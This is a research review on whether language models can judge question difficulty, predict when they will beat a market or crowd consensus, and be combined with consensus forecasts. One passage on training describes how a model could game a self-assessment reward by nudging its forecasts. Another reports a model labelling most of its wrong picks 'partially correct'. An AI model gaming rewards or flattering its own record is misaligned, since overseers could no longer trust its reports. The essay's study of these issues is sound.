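In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models questions from four exams, along with the correct answers, and asked how hard the questions would be for people. On average, the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.28 with the actual difficulty rankings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The models did best on SAT mathematics (0.41) and worst on the US medical licensing exam (0.13). GPT-5 averaged 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44.

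Capable models tend to underestimate how hard questions are for people. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports that as models became more capable, they treated most questions on a reading and writing test as easy. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study in which ten models underestimated the difficulty of a national exam in Brazil.

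How easily a model answers a question may be a poor guide to how hard people find it. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for people, 70.4% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models. These are the questions where a model can help most, but answering them would give it no sign that people struggle with them.

Li, Chen and colleagues also checked whether the difficulty ratings predicted the models' mistakes. The average AUC was only 0.56, which they took as evidence that models lack insight into their own limits. But the models had rated how hard the questions were for people, not for themselves. If people and models find different questions hard, even perfect ratings of human difficulty would predict the models' mistakes poorly. The low AUC is therefore better evidence of that difference than of a lack of insight.

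Newer models may do better. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) reports correlations for Claude Opus 5 of 0.443 on the US medical licensing exam and 0.488 on an exam for physician assistants. GPT-5's correlation on the licensing exam had been 0.36, but Claude's result covers only 201 of that exam's 667 questions, so chance could explain much of the difference.

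Asking which of two questions is harder worked better than asking for a rating. For Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model, comparisons raised the correlation on the licensing exam from 0.349 to 0.424. It picked the harder question about 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and more than 80% of the time when the two differed most in difficulty.

Another approach is to have a model play the students. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, used 631 mathematics questions from a US national assessment. When they asked open models directly what percentage of students would answer correctly, the estimates were almost unrelated to the real percentages. They then had each model answer every question as 300 students of varying ability. The average across ten models correlated with the real results at 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the grade. A group of three models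 reached 0.82 in one grade, but the researchers seem to have picked those three based on their results on the same questions.

Models that were weaker at mathematics were often better at playing students, presumably because they found some of the questions hard themselves. In the study by Li, Chen and colleagues, telling a model to act as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Today's best models may therefore be poor stand-ins for struggling students. Even so, averaging the models' difficulty ratings across several such roles raised the average correlation from 0.28 to 0.35.

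Some differences between people and models can be predicted from the question itself. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) found that models did much worse on Japanese quiz questions when the answer had no Wikipedia page, while people were largely unaffected. A model could use this clue to recognise a question on which people have the advantage. Other difficulties affect both people and models. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) found a correlation of 0.64 between a model's accuracy on survey questions and how consistently people answered them when asked twice. It suggests that ambiguous wording causes both the model's errors and people's inconsistency.

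To predict a crowd's mistake, a model has to predict which wrong answer people will share, because the percentage of people who get a question right doesn't determine whether the most popular answer is right. If 40% of people choose the right answer and 20% choose each of three wrong ones, the most popular answer is right even though most people are wrong. If 45% choose the right answer and 50% choose the same wrong one, more people are right than in the first case, but the most popular answer is wrong.

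Acquaye and colleagues also tested this, and found that the most popular wrong answer among simulated students matched the most popular one among real students on about 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. Picking one of the three or four wrong answers at random would match it 25% to 33% of the time. The simulations were much better at predicting how many students would answer wrongly than at predicting which wrong answer would be most common.

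## Can models tell in advance when they will beat the consensus?

The evidence so far suggests that models can tell only slightly better than chance when they will beat the consensus. In the one direct test, their estimates of whether they would do so had an AUC of 0.594, where 0.5 is chance. The size of the gap between the model's forecast and the consensus predicted wins almost as well (0.589). Simple arithmetic could account for the whole result, so it may not reflect any self-knowledge. The models tested were also fairly weak.

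### How the test worked

Tiwari and colleagues collected 4,974 yes-or-no questions that had already resolved, from nine sources. Of these, 2,941 came from prediction markets and 1,513 from forecasting crowds. The other 520, about a tenth of the test, concerned published data such as economic statistics, weather and share prices. For these, the rival forecast was an average of several statistical models rather than a human consensus.

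Four open models made the forecasts, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Meta's Llama 3 family. Each model's prompt included the question, the forecast date and the rules for settling the answer, but not the rival forecast, and the models could not search the web. The forecasts were hindcasts, made after the outcomes were known. Every question's forecast date was at least 31 days after the model's training cutoff, which makes it less likely that the answers leaked into the training data but doesn't rule it out.

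The models usually had little advantage over the external forecast. Even the best model had a Brier score of 0.095, about 25% worse than the 0.076 of the external forecast once corrected for its past biases.

A model won a question if its squared error was lower, by any margin, than that of the uncorrected external forecast. A tie counted as a loss. To get a comparative self-assessment, the researchers showed the model both forecasts and asked for the probability that its own would have the lower squared error. The prompt described the source of the other forecast only as "an external source", so the model might not have known whether it came from a busy market, a small crowd or a statistical formula.

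### What predicted a win

The researchers tested each signal as it stood, and again after fitting it to the results of questions that had already resolved.

| Signal | AUC as it stood | AUC after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence, four models | 0.463–0.501 | 0.533–0.572 |
| Entropy or sharpness of the forecast | 0.552 | 0.562 |
| Disagreement | 0.589 | 0.608 |
| Comparative self-assessment | 0.594 | 0.611 |
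| Predictor fitted to past wins | – | 0.681 |

Entropy and sharpness measure how close a forecast is to 0% or 100%. Elsewhere in the paper, disagreement means the gap between the model's forecast and the external one.

Verbal confidence, used without adjustment, did not help predict when a model would beat the consensus. For three of the four models, the AUC was below 0.5, meaning they were slightly more likely to lose to the consensus when they were more confident. One likely reason is that questions that seem easy to a weak model are often even easier for a market.

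Fitting helps partly by reversing a signal that points the wrong way. Reversing gpt-oss-120b's confidence, for example, would raise its AUC from 0.463 to 0.537. The fit also learns how often models win in each source, so some of the improvement doesn't come from the signal.

The predictor in the last row is a logistic regression, which turns several inputs into a probability. For each model and question, its inputs are the source and the comparative signals available at the time of the forecast. It learns from earlier questions which combinations tended to come before a win. The paper does not list each signal. The fitted versions of the single signals also used the source, so the rise from 0.611 to 0.681 presumably comes from combining signals.

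This predictor describes the model from outside. Anyone with the same record could build it, and the model need not know anything about itself.

Tiwari and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the AUCs. The questions concern 4,119 separate events or data series, and counting each once gives a standard error of roughly 0.01. The self-assessments were therefore clearly better than chance. Their advantage of 0.005 over disagreement is much less certain, and it shrinks to 0.003 after fitting.

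### Where a combined forecast gains

Tiwari and colleagues also built a forecast that combines the external probability with those of all four models, and tested whether the same signals could identify the questions where the combined forecast helps. They ranked the questions by each signal, measured how much the combined forecast improved the Brier score on the top share, and averaged the improvement over different shares. The last column shows how far each ranking got from random order towards the best possible ranking, which the paper calls the "oracle".

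| Ranking | Average improvement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.00254 | 0% |
| Verbal confidence, after fitting | 0.00295 | 11% |
| Comparative self-assessment | 0.00372 | 31% |
| Predictor fitted to past wins | 0.00502 | 65% |
| Oracle | 0.00636 | 100% |

The self-assessments look more useful here than an AUC of 0.594 would suggest. But they might have done well just by being higher on questions where the models disagreed with the market. Combining the models with the market changes little when they all agree with it, so the largest gains and losses have to come from questions where they differ. The paper does not report how well disagreement alone would have ranked the questions.

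The only confidence interval reported for this test is for the difference between the fitted predictor and verbal confidence, which was 0.0021 (95% interval 0.0014 to 0.0028). This is good evidence for keeping a record of past results, but it doesn't show how much the models' own estimates add.

### What arithmetic can explain

A model can work out its answer to the comparative prompt from its own probability and the consensus probability, because it wins whenever the outcome is on its side of the consensus. If it gave an event a 35% chance when the market was at 5%, and its estimate hasn't changed, it should put its chance of winning at 35%.

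Such answers can have an AUC above 0.5 even if the model never has an advantage. Suppose a consensus is perfectly calibrated on 400 questions, and the model's forecast is always too high:

| Questions | Consensus | Model | Times the model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 15% | 10 |
| 100 | 5% | 35% | 5 |
| 100 | 20% | 30% | 20 |

The consensus has an average Brier score of 0.076 here, the same as in the study, and the model's is 0.106. If the model gives its own forecast on each question as its chance of beating the consensus, its answers have an AUC of 0.56. Ranking the questions by the consensus forecast instead gives an AUC of 0.68.

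The actual AUC of 0.594 is between the two. That doesn't prove that arithmetic produced it, because the result depends on where the forecasts lie. Without the 100 questions on which the model answers 35%, its answers would do considerably better. But a formula that uses no information about the question or the model's abilities could easily produce an AUC of this size.

Disagreement with the market may work for a similar reason. A model has more room to differ from the market when the price is near 50%, and if it moves in the wrong direction from there, it still beats the market almost half the time.

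A model's stated chance of beating the consensus can also be converted back into a probability for the event. If a model that forecast 35% against a consensus of 5% now puts its chance of winning at only 10%, it is implicitly giving the event a 10% probability. The comparative prompt is then an indirect way to ask for a second forecast after the model has seen the consensus. That second forecast might be good, but we would have to score the implied probabilities like any other forecast to find out.

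Frequent wins also don't show that the model's forecast is better. In the example, the model wins most often when the consensus is 20%, but its expected squared error there is 0.01 higher than the consensus's. Asking for the expected difference in squared error would be closer to what a user needs, but a model that assumes its own forecast is correct can also calculate this by squaring the gap between its forecast and the consensus.

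### How to test for self-knowledge

The most informative control would be to predict wins from the two forecasts and the source alone, then test whether adding the model's self-assessment improves predictions on later questions. If it doesn't, the self-assessment contains nothing that an outsider couldn't calculate. Tiwari and colleagues do not report this comparison.

A simpler version would compare questions with nearly identical pairs of forecasts, such as a few hundred markets priced at about 10% where the model said about 20%. The model's chance of beating the market, calculated from those two numbers alone, would be almost the same for every question. If the model still gives itself higher chances on the questions where it goes on to beat the market, it must be using something else, such as doubts about how it read a particular question.

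Researchers could also show the model the two numbers without the question. If the AUC stayed the same, the question's content would have contributed nothing.

Another check is to swap the labels, so that the prompt presents the market's 5% as the model's forecast and the model's 35% as the external one. A coherent model that gave itself a 30% chance of winning before the swap should give 70% after it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in answers presented as their own, which is some reason to expect a different result. They interpret this as a form of self-consistency, in which the model treats having produced an answer as a reason to believe it. A prompt that begins by telling a model which forecast is its own may produce the same bias.

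Even a model that passed these tests might only know what AI systems in general find hard. If another model did just as well when given the same question and the same two forecasts, the original model would have no special insight into itself.

### Evidence from stronger models

A limited search found no replication of the test with frontier models. This is a serious gap, because the models tested were far behind the bots that nearly matched professional forecasters in Wilson's summer 2026 results. Models with search may also have better reasons to claim that they can beat the consensus. For example, a model might find a court filing published an hour ago and see that the price hasn't moved. The four models in the test could not do this. Tiwari and colleagues say that their experiments do not establish whether combining would help as much with frontier models or models that search.

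The closest evidence comes from betting. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament about a day before kick-off. The models could search the web, and each could bet up to $100 of virtual money per match at real odds. Anyone who bets to make money is in effect claiming that the odds are wrong.

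| Model | Bets | Return | Share of bets against the favourite | Return on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | −18.1% | 58% | −24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | +8.0% | 36% | −14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | +3.7% | 14% | −12% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 104 | +10.3% | 5% | +33% |

The paper's abstract says that betting against the market lost money for all four models, but Grok's five such bets made a profit.

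None of the four models showed skill at choosing when to bet. Gemini and Grok bet on nearly every match. Claude and GPT-5.5 were more selective, but both made less than the return of about 10% they would have earned by staking $100 on the favourite in every match. Claude mentioned the betting odds in every forecast but bet against the favourite more often than not. It also tended to stake more when it was less confident, because it rated underdogs as good value.

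The results are only weak evidence that the models lack self-knowledge, though. In this tournament, favourites won more often than their odds implied, which hurt anyone backing underdogs. Claude made about 42 bets against the favourite. If each had a one-in-four chance of winning and paid four times the stake, luck alone would typically move the return by about 27 percentage points, more than Claude's actual loss on them. The models' probabilities for the first-listed team also followed the market's very closely (correlations of 0.97 to 0.99), so there was little disagreement to test. None of the four models had a better Brier score than the market.

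A profit would not have shown that a model knew where its forecast was better, either. Gu and colleagues prove that a bettor can make money with forecasts that are less accurate than the price. If the market's probability is g, the model's is p and the true chance is t, a bet proportional to the gap between p and g has an expected profit proportional to

(p − g)(t − g)

A model's expected profit from betting against the market price is positive whenever the true chance is on the model's side of the price. Its forecast is more accurate than the price only when the true chance is on the model's side of the midpoint between the two. In one of the paper's examples, the price is 50%, the forecast is 90% and the true chance is 60%. Buying at 50 cents makes an average of 10 cents per contract, though the forecast is three times as far from the true chance as the price is.

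Gu and colleagues also simulated bets on 94,453 forecasts by 18 frontier models. Three of the leading entries, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored slightly better than the market, with 95% intervals that just excluded zero, though picking out the leaders makes such results look stronger than they are. For all three, betting more on larger disagreements with the market earned clearly more than betting less on them. This fits *TimeSeek*'s finding that Claude's strong disagreements with the market did well when the price was near 50%. But anyone with both the model's and the market's forecasts can see how far apart they are, and Gu and colleagues did not ask the models to judge which of their disagreements deserved the most trust.

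A high win rate also doesn't show that a model can tell in advance when it will beat the consensus. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, describes a live test for *Fortune* in which an AI system from the startup Samaya forecast the quarterly earnings or revenue of 50 large companies. Its forecasts were closer than the Wall Street analysts' consensus for 40 of them. *Fortune* and Samaya chose the companies together, and Samaya delivered each forecast at least a day before the company reported.

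Someone who predicted that the AI would win every time would have been right 80% of the time, but the AUC of that prediction would be 0.5, because it doesn't distinguish the 40 wins from the ten losses. Samaya's chief executive, Maithra Raghu, suggested that company size might help distinguish them. The analysts tended to do better on very big companies, which attract a lot of private research that was mostly missing from the AI's training material. This rule is plausible, and anyone could test it next quarter by naming the companies in advance. But Raghu offered it after the results were known, so it doesn't show that anyone, human or AI, knew beforehand where the system would lose.

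### When the model copies the market

A model that builds its forecast from the market price has little independent judgment to compare with that price. An AI system seems to have done this in the *Financial Times* test of July 2026, where it only matched the market on US Federal Reserve decisions. According to Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the result, the newspaper ran the system on past decisions, with controls to keep later information out of its training data.

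The system's written reasoning helps explain why it did no better. A week before the September 2025 meeting, it wrote that its forecast started from Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that derives the chances of a rate change from futures prices. It first put the chance of a cut below 90%, then converged with the market. The newspaper concluded that the system did not yet have "the judgment to see where the market errs".

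Matching the market on average would not be enough to support that conclusion, because a system could also do so by beating the market on half the decisions and losing on the other half. The reliance on market trackers is better evidence, but the system was not asked when it expected to beat the market, and the decisions may have left little room to do so. For example, a forecast of about 90% for the September 2025 cut had a squared error of only 0.01.

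*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls such comparisons circular, since a model that finds the market price can repeat it. Human forecasters can see the price too, but they have an incentive to improve on it. The paper therefore proposes measuring how much better a system forecasts than the crowd. With that measure, researchers can give the system the price openly.

That is a sensible way to measure accuracy, but it makes comparative self-assessment harder to study. If seeing a market price of 70% moves a model's forecast from 55% to 69%, there is little disagreement left for it to judge. Tiwari and colleagues avoided this by collecting the model's forecast before revealing the external one. If the model can search the web, researchers would also have to block pages that report market prices.

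### Track records and training

The limited search also found no study that showed models their past results against a consensus, or that rewarded them in training for correct claims about how their judgment compares with one, though the search for such studies was less thorough.

The closest work on track records keeps the record outside the model. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes a system that measures a model's confidence by its self-consistency, or how well its repeated answers agree. The system sorts this confidence into levels, learns from experience how often the model is right at each level, and uses that record to decide when to pass a question to an expert. The confidence doesn't have to be calibrated, and high confidence doesn't even have to mean high accuracy, because the system relies on observed accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues' fitted predictor takes a similar approach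 to predicting wins over a consensus.

Showing the record to the model itself might not add much. In experiments by Barkan and colleagues, feedback mostly corrected models' average confidence, and Blandfort and Pawar found that models given their own past results predicted themselves no better than an outside analyst did. However, a model could find patterns that a fixed formula would miss, such as having lost to the consensus mainly on questions with unusual settlement rules.

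The record would have to consist of actual scores, not the model's own reviews of its work. After each World Cup match, Ding and colleagues gave the models the final score and asked them to assess their forecasts. GPT-5.5 labelled only 36% of its wrong picks "incorrect" and another 55% "partially correct". Gemini labelled 86% of its wrong picks "incorrect".

Training research has so far focused on whether a model can do a task rather than whether it can do it better than someone else. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether models can get better at judging their own capability without losing other abilities, and whether the improvement carries over to unfamiliar tasks. A comparative version could have the model estimate its chance of beating the consensus and penalise the squared error of that estimate once the outcome is known.

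A model could exploit this reward if the same training could also change its forecasts. Whenever a well-calibrated consensus was 10%, the model could forecast 9%, claim a 90% chance of beating it, and be right about its chances without having learned anything about the event or its own abilities. To prevent this, researchers could fix the model's forecasts first and train only its claims about whether they will beat the consensus. They would still need to check that the trained model did better than a formula using only the forecast and the consensus.

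## How should a model's answer be combined with the consensus?

Someone with both a consensus forecast and a model's forecast can keep the consensus, replace it with the model's forecast, or adjust it part of the way towards the model's forecast. Adjusting usually works best. Even a model that is clearly less accurate than the market can improve the market's forecast, as long as it tends to differ from the market in the direction that corrects the market's errors. Past results are the best guide to how far to adjust, since models can barely predict when their forecasts will be more accurate than the consensus.

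### The best size of adjustment

Let g be the consensus, f the model's forecast and y the outcome (1 or 0). Two differences matter:

d = f − g (the model's disagreement with the consensus)

e = g − y (the consensus's error)

Moving the consensus a fraction w of the way towards the model gives the forecast g + wd, which has an error of e + wd. Writing E[ ] for an average over many questions, its Brier score is

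E[(e + wd)²] = E[e²] + 2wE[de] + w²E[d²]

The first term, E[e²], is the consensus's own Brier score. Keeping the consensus means w = 0, and replacing it means w = 1. The score is a parabola in w, and its lowest point is at

best weight = −E[de] / E[d²]

The Brier score there is lower than the consensus's by

combination value = E[de]² / E[d²]

Tiwari and colleagues contrast this with the replacement advantage, −2E[de] − E[d²], which comes from setting w = 1. They derive both formulas.

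The average E[de] measures whether the model disagrees in the right direction. In the interest-rate case, the market is at 70% and the model at 55%, so d is −0.15. If the Fed does not cut rates, the market's error is 0.70 and de is −0.105. If it does cut, the error is −0.30 and de is +0.045. If the same two forecasts came up many times and cuts followed 70% of the time, de would average zero and the best weight on the model would be zero. If cuts followed 67% of the time, de would average −0.0045, and reversing the sign and dividing by 0.15² gives a best weight of 0.2. That weight moves the forecast from 70% to 67%, which is the true frequency.

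Now suppose the consensus has a Brier score of 0.08, E[d²] is 0.04 (a typical disagreement of 20 percentage points) and E[de] is −0.008. The best weight is again 0.2.

| Weight on the model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0 (keep the consensus) | 0.0800 |
| 0.1 | 0.0788 |
| 0.2 (best) | 0.0784 |
| 0.4 | 0.0800 |
| 0.5 (plain average) | 0.0820 |
| 1 (use the model alone) | 0.1040 |

The model alone is 30% worse than the consensus, but giving it a fifth of the weight makes the combined answer 2% better than the consensus. A plain average would be worse than the consensus alone. It is safer to give the model too little weight than too much, because half the best weight always captures three-quarters of the possible gain, while anything above twice the best weight is worse than using the consensus alone.

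The replacement advantage also equals E[d²] × (2 × best weight − 1), so a model is more accurate than the consensus only if its best weight is above one half. Knowing which is more accurate therefore tells us whether the best weight is above or below one half, but not whether it is 0.4 or zero.

The best weight can also be negative, which moves the consensus away from the model's answer. Suppose a crowd forecasts 70% for events that happen 80% of the time, and a cautious model gives 60% for all of them. The best weight is −1, which turns 70% into 80%. The model contributes nothing here, because the crowd's forecasts were too close to 50% and anyone with the crowd's record could have corrected them. A fair test of what a model adds therefore compares the combined forecast with a consensus already corrected for such biases.

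### Learning the weights from past results

Nobody knows E[de] and E[d²] in advance, so the weight has to come from questions that have already resolved. In the example above, 50 questions would give the best weight a standard error of about 0.2, as large as the weight itself. Even 800 questions would leave an error of about 0.05. (Both figures assume that the consensus's errors are about as large when the model disagrees strongly as when it barely disagrees.)

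The best weight can also vary from one source of forecasts to another. Suppose it is 0.3 for one source and 0.1 for another, each covering half the questions, with E[d²] at 0.04 for both. Using 0.2 everywhere lowers the Brier score by 0.0016 on average, and using the right weight for each source lowers it by 0.0020. But each weight is then estimated from fewer questions, so estimation errors can easily cancel the extra gain.

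The competence gate, the method that Tiwari and colleagues propose, is a compromise between one set of weights and many. It works as follows for each new question:

1. Collect the external forecast, the forecasts of four models, and every earlier question whose outcome was already known on the forecast date.
2. Find the five weights, adding up to one, that would have given the lowest average squared error on all those earlier questions. A small penalty discourages large weights, but weights may be negative.
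3. Do the same using only the earlier questions from the new question's source, such as the prediction market Manifold.
4. Blend the two sets of weights. If the source has n earlier questions, its own weights count for n/(n + 50) and the general weights count for the rest. A source's own weights therefore count for a sixth after 10 questions, half after 50 and nine-tenths after 450. This step is called shrinkage.
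5. Add up the five forecasts using the blended weights, and set any result below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit.
6. Recalibrate the result against the gate's own past forecasts. If events that it put at about 20% happened 15% of the time, a new 20% becomes 15%. This step can make neighbouring forecasts equal but never reverses their order.

Until 150 questions have resolved, the gate returns the external forecast unchanged.

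Tiwari and colleagues tested it on their 4,974 questions.

| Forecast | Brier score | Compared with the recalibrated external forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.0946 | 24.94% worse |
| Best mix of the four models | 0.0873 | 15.30% worse |
| External forecast, recalibrated | 0.0757 | – |
| Combination, same weights for every source | 0.0743 | 1.91% better |
| Combination, weights by source, none negative | 0.0739 | 2.47% better |
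| Competence gate | 0.0732 | 3.35% better |
| Most accurate of the more complex methods | 0.0730 | 3.57% better |

The gate's 3.35% gain has a 95% interval of 1.80% to 4.90%. Recalibration explains little of this gain. Applying the gate's recalibration method to the external forecast alone gave a score of 0.0756, and the gate still improves on that by about 3.1%. Four more complex methods, which could use features such as the time left and the size of the disagreement, scored slightly better than the gate, but by too little to rule out chance. A simple record of which forecast was right in each source seems enough to get most of the benefit.

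A second test was inconclusive. On 1,173 later, held-out questions, the gate lowered the Brier score by 0.0023, close to the 0.0025 in the main test, but the 95% interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049. The researchers estimate that they would have needed nearly 1,800 independent events, and they had 947. The models also made their forecasts after the events had happened, so leaked outcomes could have made their disagreements with the consensus look more useful than they are.

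### Busy markets leave less to add

The gate improved Polymarket's forecasts by only 0.6%, with a 95% interval that included zero. It improved Manifold's by 5.1% and those from INFER, a forecasting platform, by 6.7%. To see whether participation could explain such differences, Tiwari and colleagues ranked the market and crowd questions within each source by amount of trading or number of participants, then divided them into four equal groups.

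| Participation | Average weight on the models | Gain in a separate test (Brier score) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.202 | 0.00199 |
| Second quarter | 0.149 | 0.00133 |
| Third quarter | 0.083 | 0.00070 |
| Highest quarter | 0.029 | 0.00015 |

The gate doesn't take into account how busy a market is, so the fall in average weight from 0.202 to 0.029 isn't direct evidence that models deserve less weight in busy markets. At any one time, the gate gives every question from the same source the same weights. Questions were ranked within each source, so each quarter of the ranking has about the same mix of sources, and the difference in average weight must come mainly from timing. For example, busy questions may have come later, after the gate had reduced the models' weight.

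The last column of the table is better evidence. The researchers fitted a separate weight to the earlier questions in each participation quartile and applied it to the later ones. The gain fell steadily as participation rose, and in the top quartile it was indistinguishable from zero. This agrees with the small gain on Polymarket. The gain probably shrinks because more traders bring more of the available information into the price, although questions with more traders may also differ from the others in subject or difficulty.

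### How much weight does a stronger system deserve?

The four models in that test were weak and could not search the web. Alur and colleagues calculated the best weights for combining forecasts from their much stronger system, the AIA Forecaster, with market prices on 1,610 questions from liquid markets. The weights had to be non-negative and sum to one. The best weight was 0.33 on the system's forecasts (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47) and 0.67 on the market price.

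The system alone had a Brier score of 0.126, the market 0.111, and the combination 0.106, about 4% better than the market. The researchers scored each question with weights fitted to all the others, so the gain does not come from fitting the weights to the same answers. The questions were five snapshots of each of 322 markets, so the interval for the weight may be too narrow if the calculation treated the snapshots as independent.

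The same researchers also fitted weights on 76 market questions from ForecastBench. The system got 0.87 of the weight, and combining its forecast with the market price worsened its score slightly, from 0.075 to 0.079 (lower is better). This is weak evidence for replacing the consensus, because the forecast had probably already taken the price into account. In a separate comparison, the system also scored 0.075 when its prompt included the market price, but 0.085 when it didn't.

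The best weight for a strong model's forecast is not always positive. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved what four commercial search services returned for 150 open market questions in September 2026. After the questions had resolved, they gave models the saved results, except any that revealed the market price. The market alone scored 0.176, where lower is better. Mixing in a model at a weight of 0.2 gave 0.179, and a weight of 0.5 gave 0.189. A parabola through these three scores is lowest at a weight of about −0.1. That figure is very rough because the scores are rounded, but no rounding would make the best weight more than slightly positive.

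The models' searches may explain the difference from the AIA Forecaster. Its agents choose each search based on what they have read so far, while the models in ForecastGym had to use results from searches that another model had planned. On the forecasts with the largest gaps to the market, Tao and colleagues attribute nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the searches missed as to information the models misread. Changing the search service moved a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between models. A weight learned with one search tool may therefore be wrong for the same model with another. The test also had only 144 scored questions, too few to rule out a small positive weight.

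A single weight also assumes that all of a model's disagreements with the crowd are equally informative. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) instead varies the weight by question, using a system that forecasts each question several times and moves the average closer to the crowd's forecast when the results differ more. This is sensible when a model is guessing, but it doesn't account for how reliable the crowd is. It would also give nearly all of the weight to a model that makes the same mistake every time.

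Lee and colleagues suggest letting the weights depend on how far a market is from closing and how uncertain its price is. Their results show why this could help. When prices were near 50%, Claude's strong disagreements were accurate enough to deserve a lot of weight. When prices were near 0% or 100%, its forecasts were far worse than the price, but a small weight might still have been useful. For example, if the price is 5%, the true chance is 20% and the model says 59%, the model is further off than the price, but giving it a weight of 0.28 brings the combined forecast to about 20%.

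### When only one answer can be used

Some answers cannot be averaged. A radiologist has to decide whether a scan shows a tumour, and a lender has to approve or refuse a loan. The weight on the model must then be 0 or 1, so the decision is whether to defer to the consensus. Where averaging is possible, deferring wastes the information in the model's answer. In the worked example, the model's average score is 0.104 and the consensus's is 0.08. Someone who knew only those averages would defer on every question and gain nothing over the consensus, while giving the model a weight of 0.2 would gain 0.0016.

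Researchers call the general problem learning to defer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* traces it to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), who trained a classifier and its deferral rule together. Later methods leave the model unchanged and learn only when to defer, which suits language models that users cannot retrain.

The system in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, from October 2026, is of this second kind. Besides its record of how often the model is right at each level of confidence, it takes into account how busy the human experts are. It defers when

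cost of an error × (1 − model's accuracy at this confidence) > cost of a review + cost of the delay

Suppose an error costs $10, a review costs $1, and adding a case to the queue costs another $0.50 in delays. The system should defer whenever the model's accuracy is below 85%. If the queue grows until each extra case costs $3 in delays, the system should defer only when the model's accuracy is below 60%.

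The system gets feedback on whether the model was right only when it defers. If the model happens to do well on the first few cases at some confidence level, the system could start accepting all its answers at that level and get no further feedback, even if most of them are wrong. To avoid this, the system uses the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the record, so it defers often at first and less often as evidence accumulates. Forecasting doesn't have this problem as long as both forecasts are saved, because the outcome becomes known whichever one was used.

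A bigger difference is that this system assumes its experts are always right. Human consensus is often wrong, so the rule would also need the consensus's accuracy on similar questions. The same assumption can make the risk-coverage curve, a standard way of judging deferral, misleading. The curve plots the model's error rate (the risk) against the share of questions it answers (the coverage), starting with those it is most confident about. A curve that starts low and rises means the model's confidence is informative.

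The curve says nothing about how well the consensus does on the questions the model passes on. Consider again the 200 invented questions from the start of the report, on which the model was confident about the easy half:

| Share the model answers | Model's error rate on its share | Error rate on all 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.5% |
| Its most confident half | 5.0% | 27.5% |
| All | 22.5% | 22.5% |

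The half-and-half arrangement has the most errors overall, but it looks excellent in the middle column, which is the usual risk-coverage curve. A more useful curve here would show the error of the whole arrangement, or its improvement over the consensus alone.

### What happens when the model sees the consensus first

All of these methods need a model's forecast and a consensus that differ in informative ways. Many systems instead put the consensus in the model's prompt, which usually improves the model's forecast but can make the combined forecast worse.

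*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test. GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament, then saw the human crowd's median and could revise their answers. The prompt warned them against giving the crowd too little weight or too much. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. But a plain average of each model's first forecast and the crowd's median scored better, at 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2.

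Both models changed their answers more when they started further from the crowd's, which is reasonable, but simply averaging each model's original answer with the crowd's was more accurate. The differences were small, and Schoenegger and colleagues asked each question three times and counted the answers separately, which makes the results look more certain than 31 questions can justify. Both models are also very old now.

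Tiwari and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. Their models forecast all 4,974 questions twice, once without the external forecast and once with it in the prompt.

| | External forecast hidden | External forecast shown |
|---|---|---|
| Models' own Brier score | 0.1017 | 0.0979 |
| Average disagreement | 12.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Correlation with the external forecast | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Best weight on the models | 0.133 | 0.063 |
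| Combination value | 0.00153 | 0.00072 |

The models were more accurate when they saw the external forecast, but combining their answers with that forecast then improved it by less than half as much. A developer who looked only at the models' own scores would conclude that showing them the consensus had helped.

The models' move toward the consensus does not by itself explain why the combination value fell. If a model halved every disagreement, E[de] would halve and E[d²] would fall to a quarter, so E[de]²/E[d²] would stay the same, and doubling the model's weight would undo the change. Disagreements shrank from 12.6 to 7.2 points. If they had all shrunk in proportion, the best weight would have risen to about 0.23, but it fell to 0.063. The models must have given up a larger share of their useful disagreements than of their useless ones, or added new errors. Tiwari and colleagues also caution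 that imitation may not be the whole cause.

This is some evidence against expecting a model to keep its disagreement with the consensus when it has good reasons and drop it otherwise. A model that could do this would have a higher combination value after seeing the consensus, but these models had a lower one. A stronger model might behave differently.

### Does the model add anything to the price it sees?

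Dominus compared ForecastBench's baseline models with and without the market price, using 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts from 30 runs. Having the price improved 29 of the 30 runs, with a median gain of 15.66 points on the Brier Index. But the typical score with the price was 68.1, lower than the 70.93 for submitting the price unchanged. The models had no search tools, so they had little basis for changing the price.

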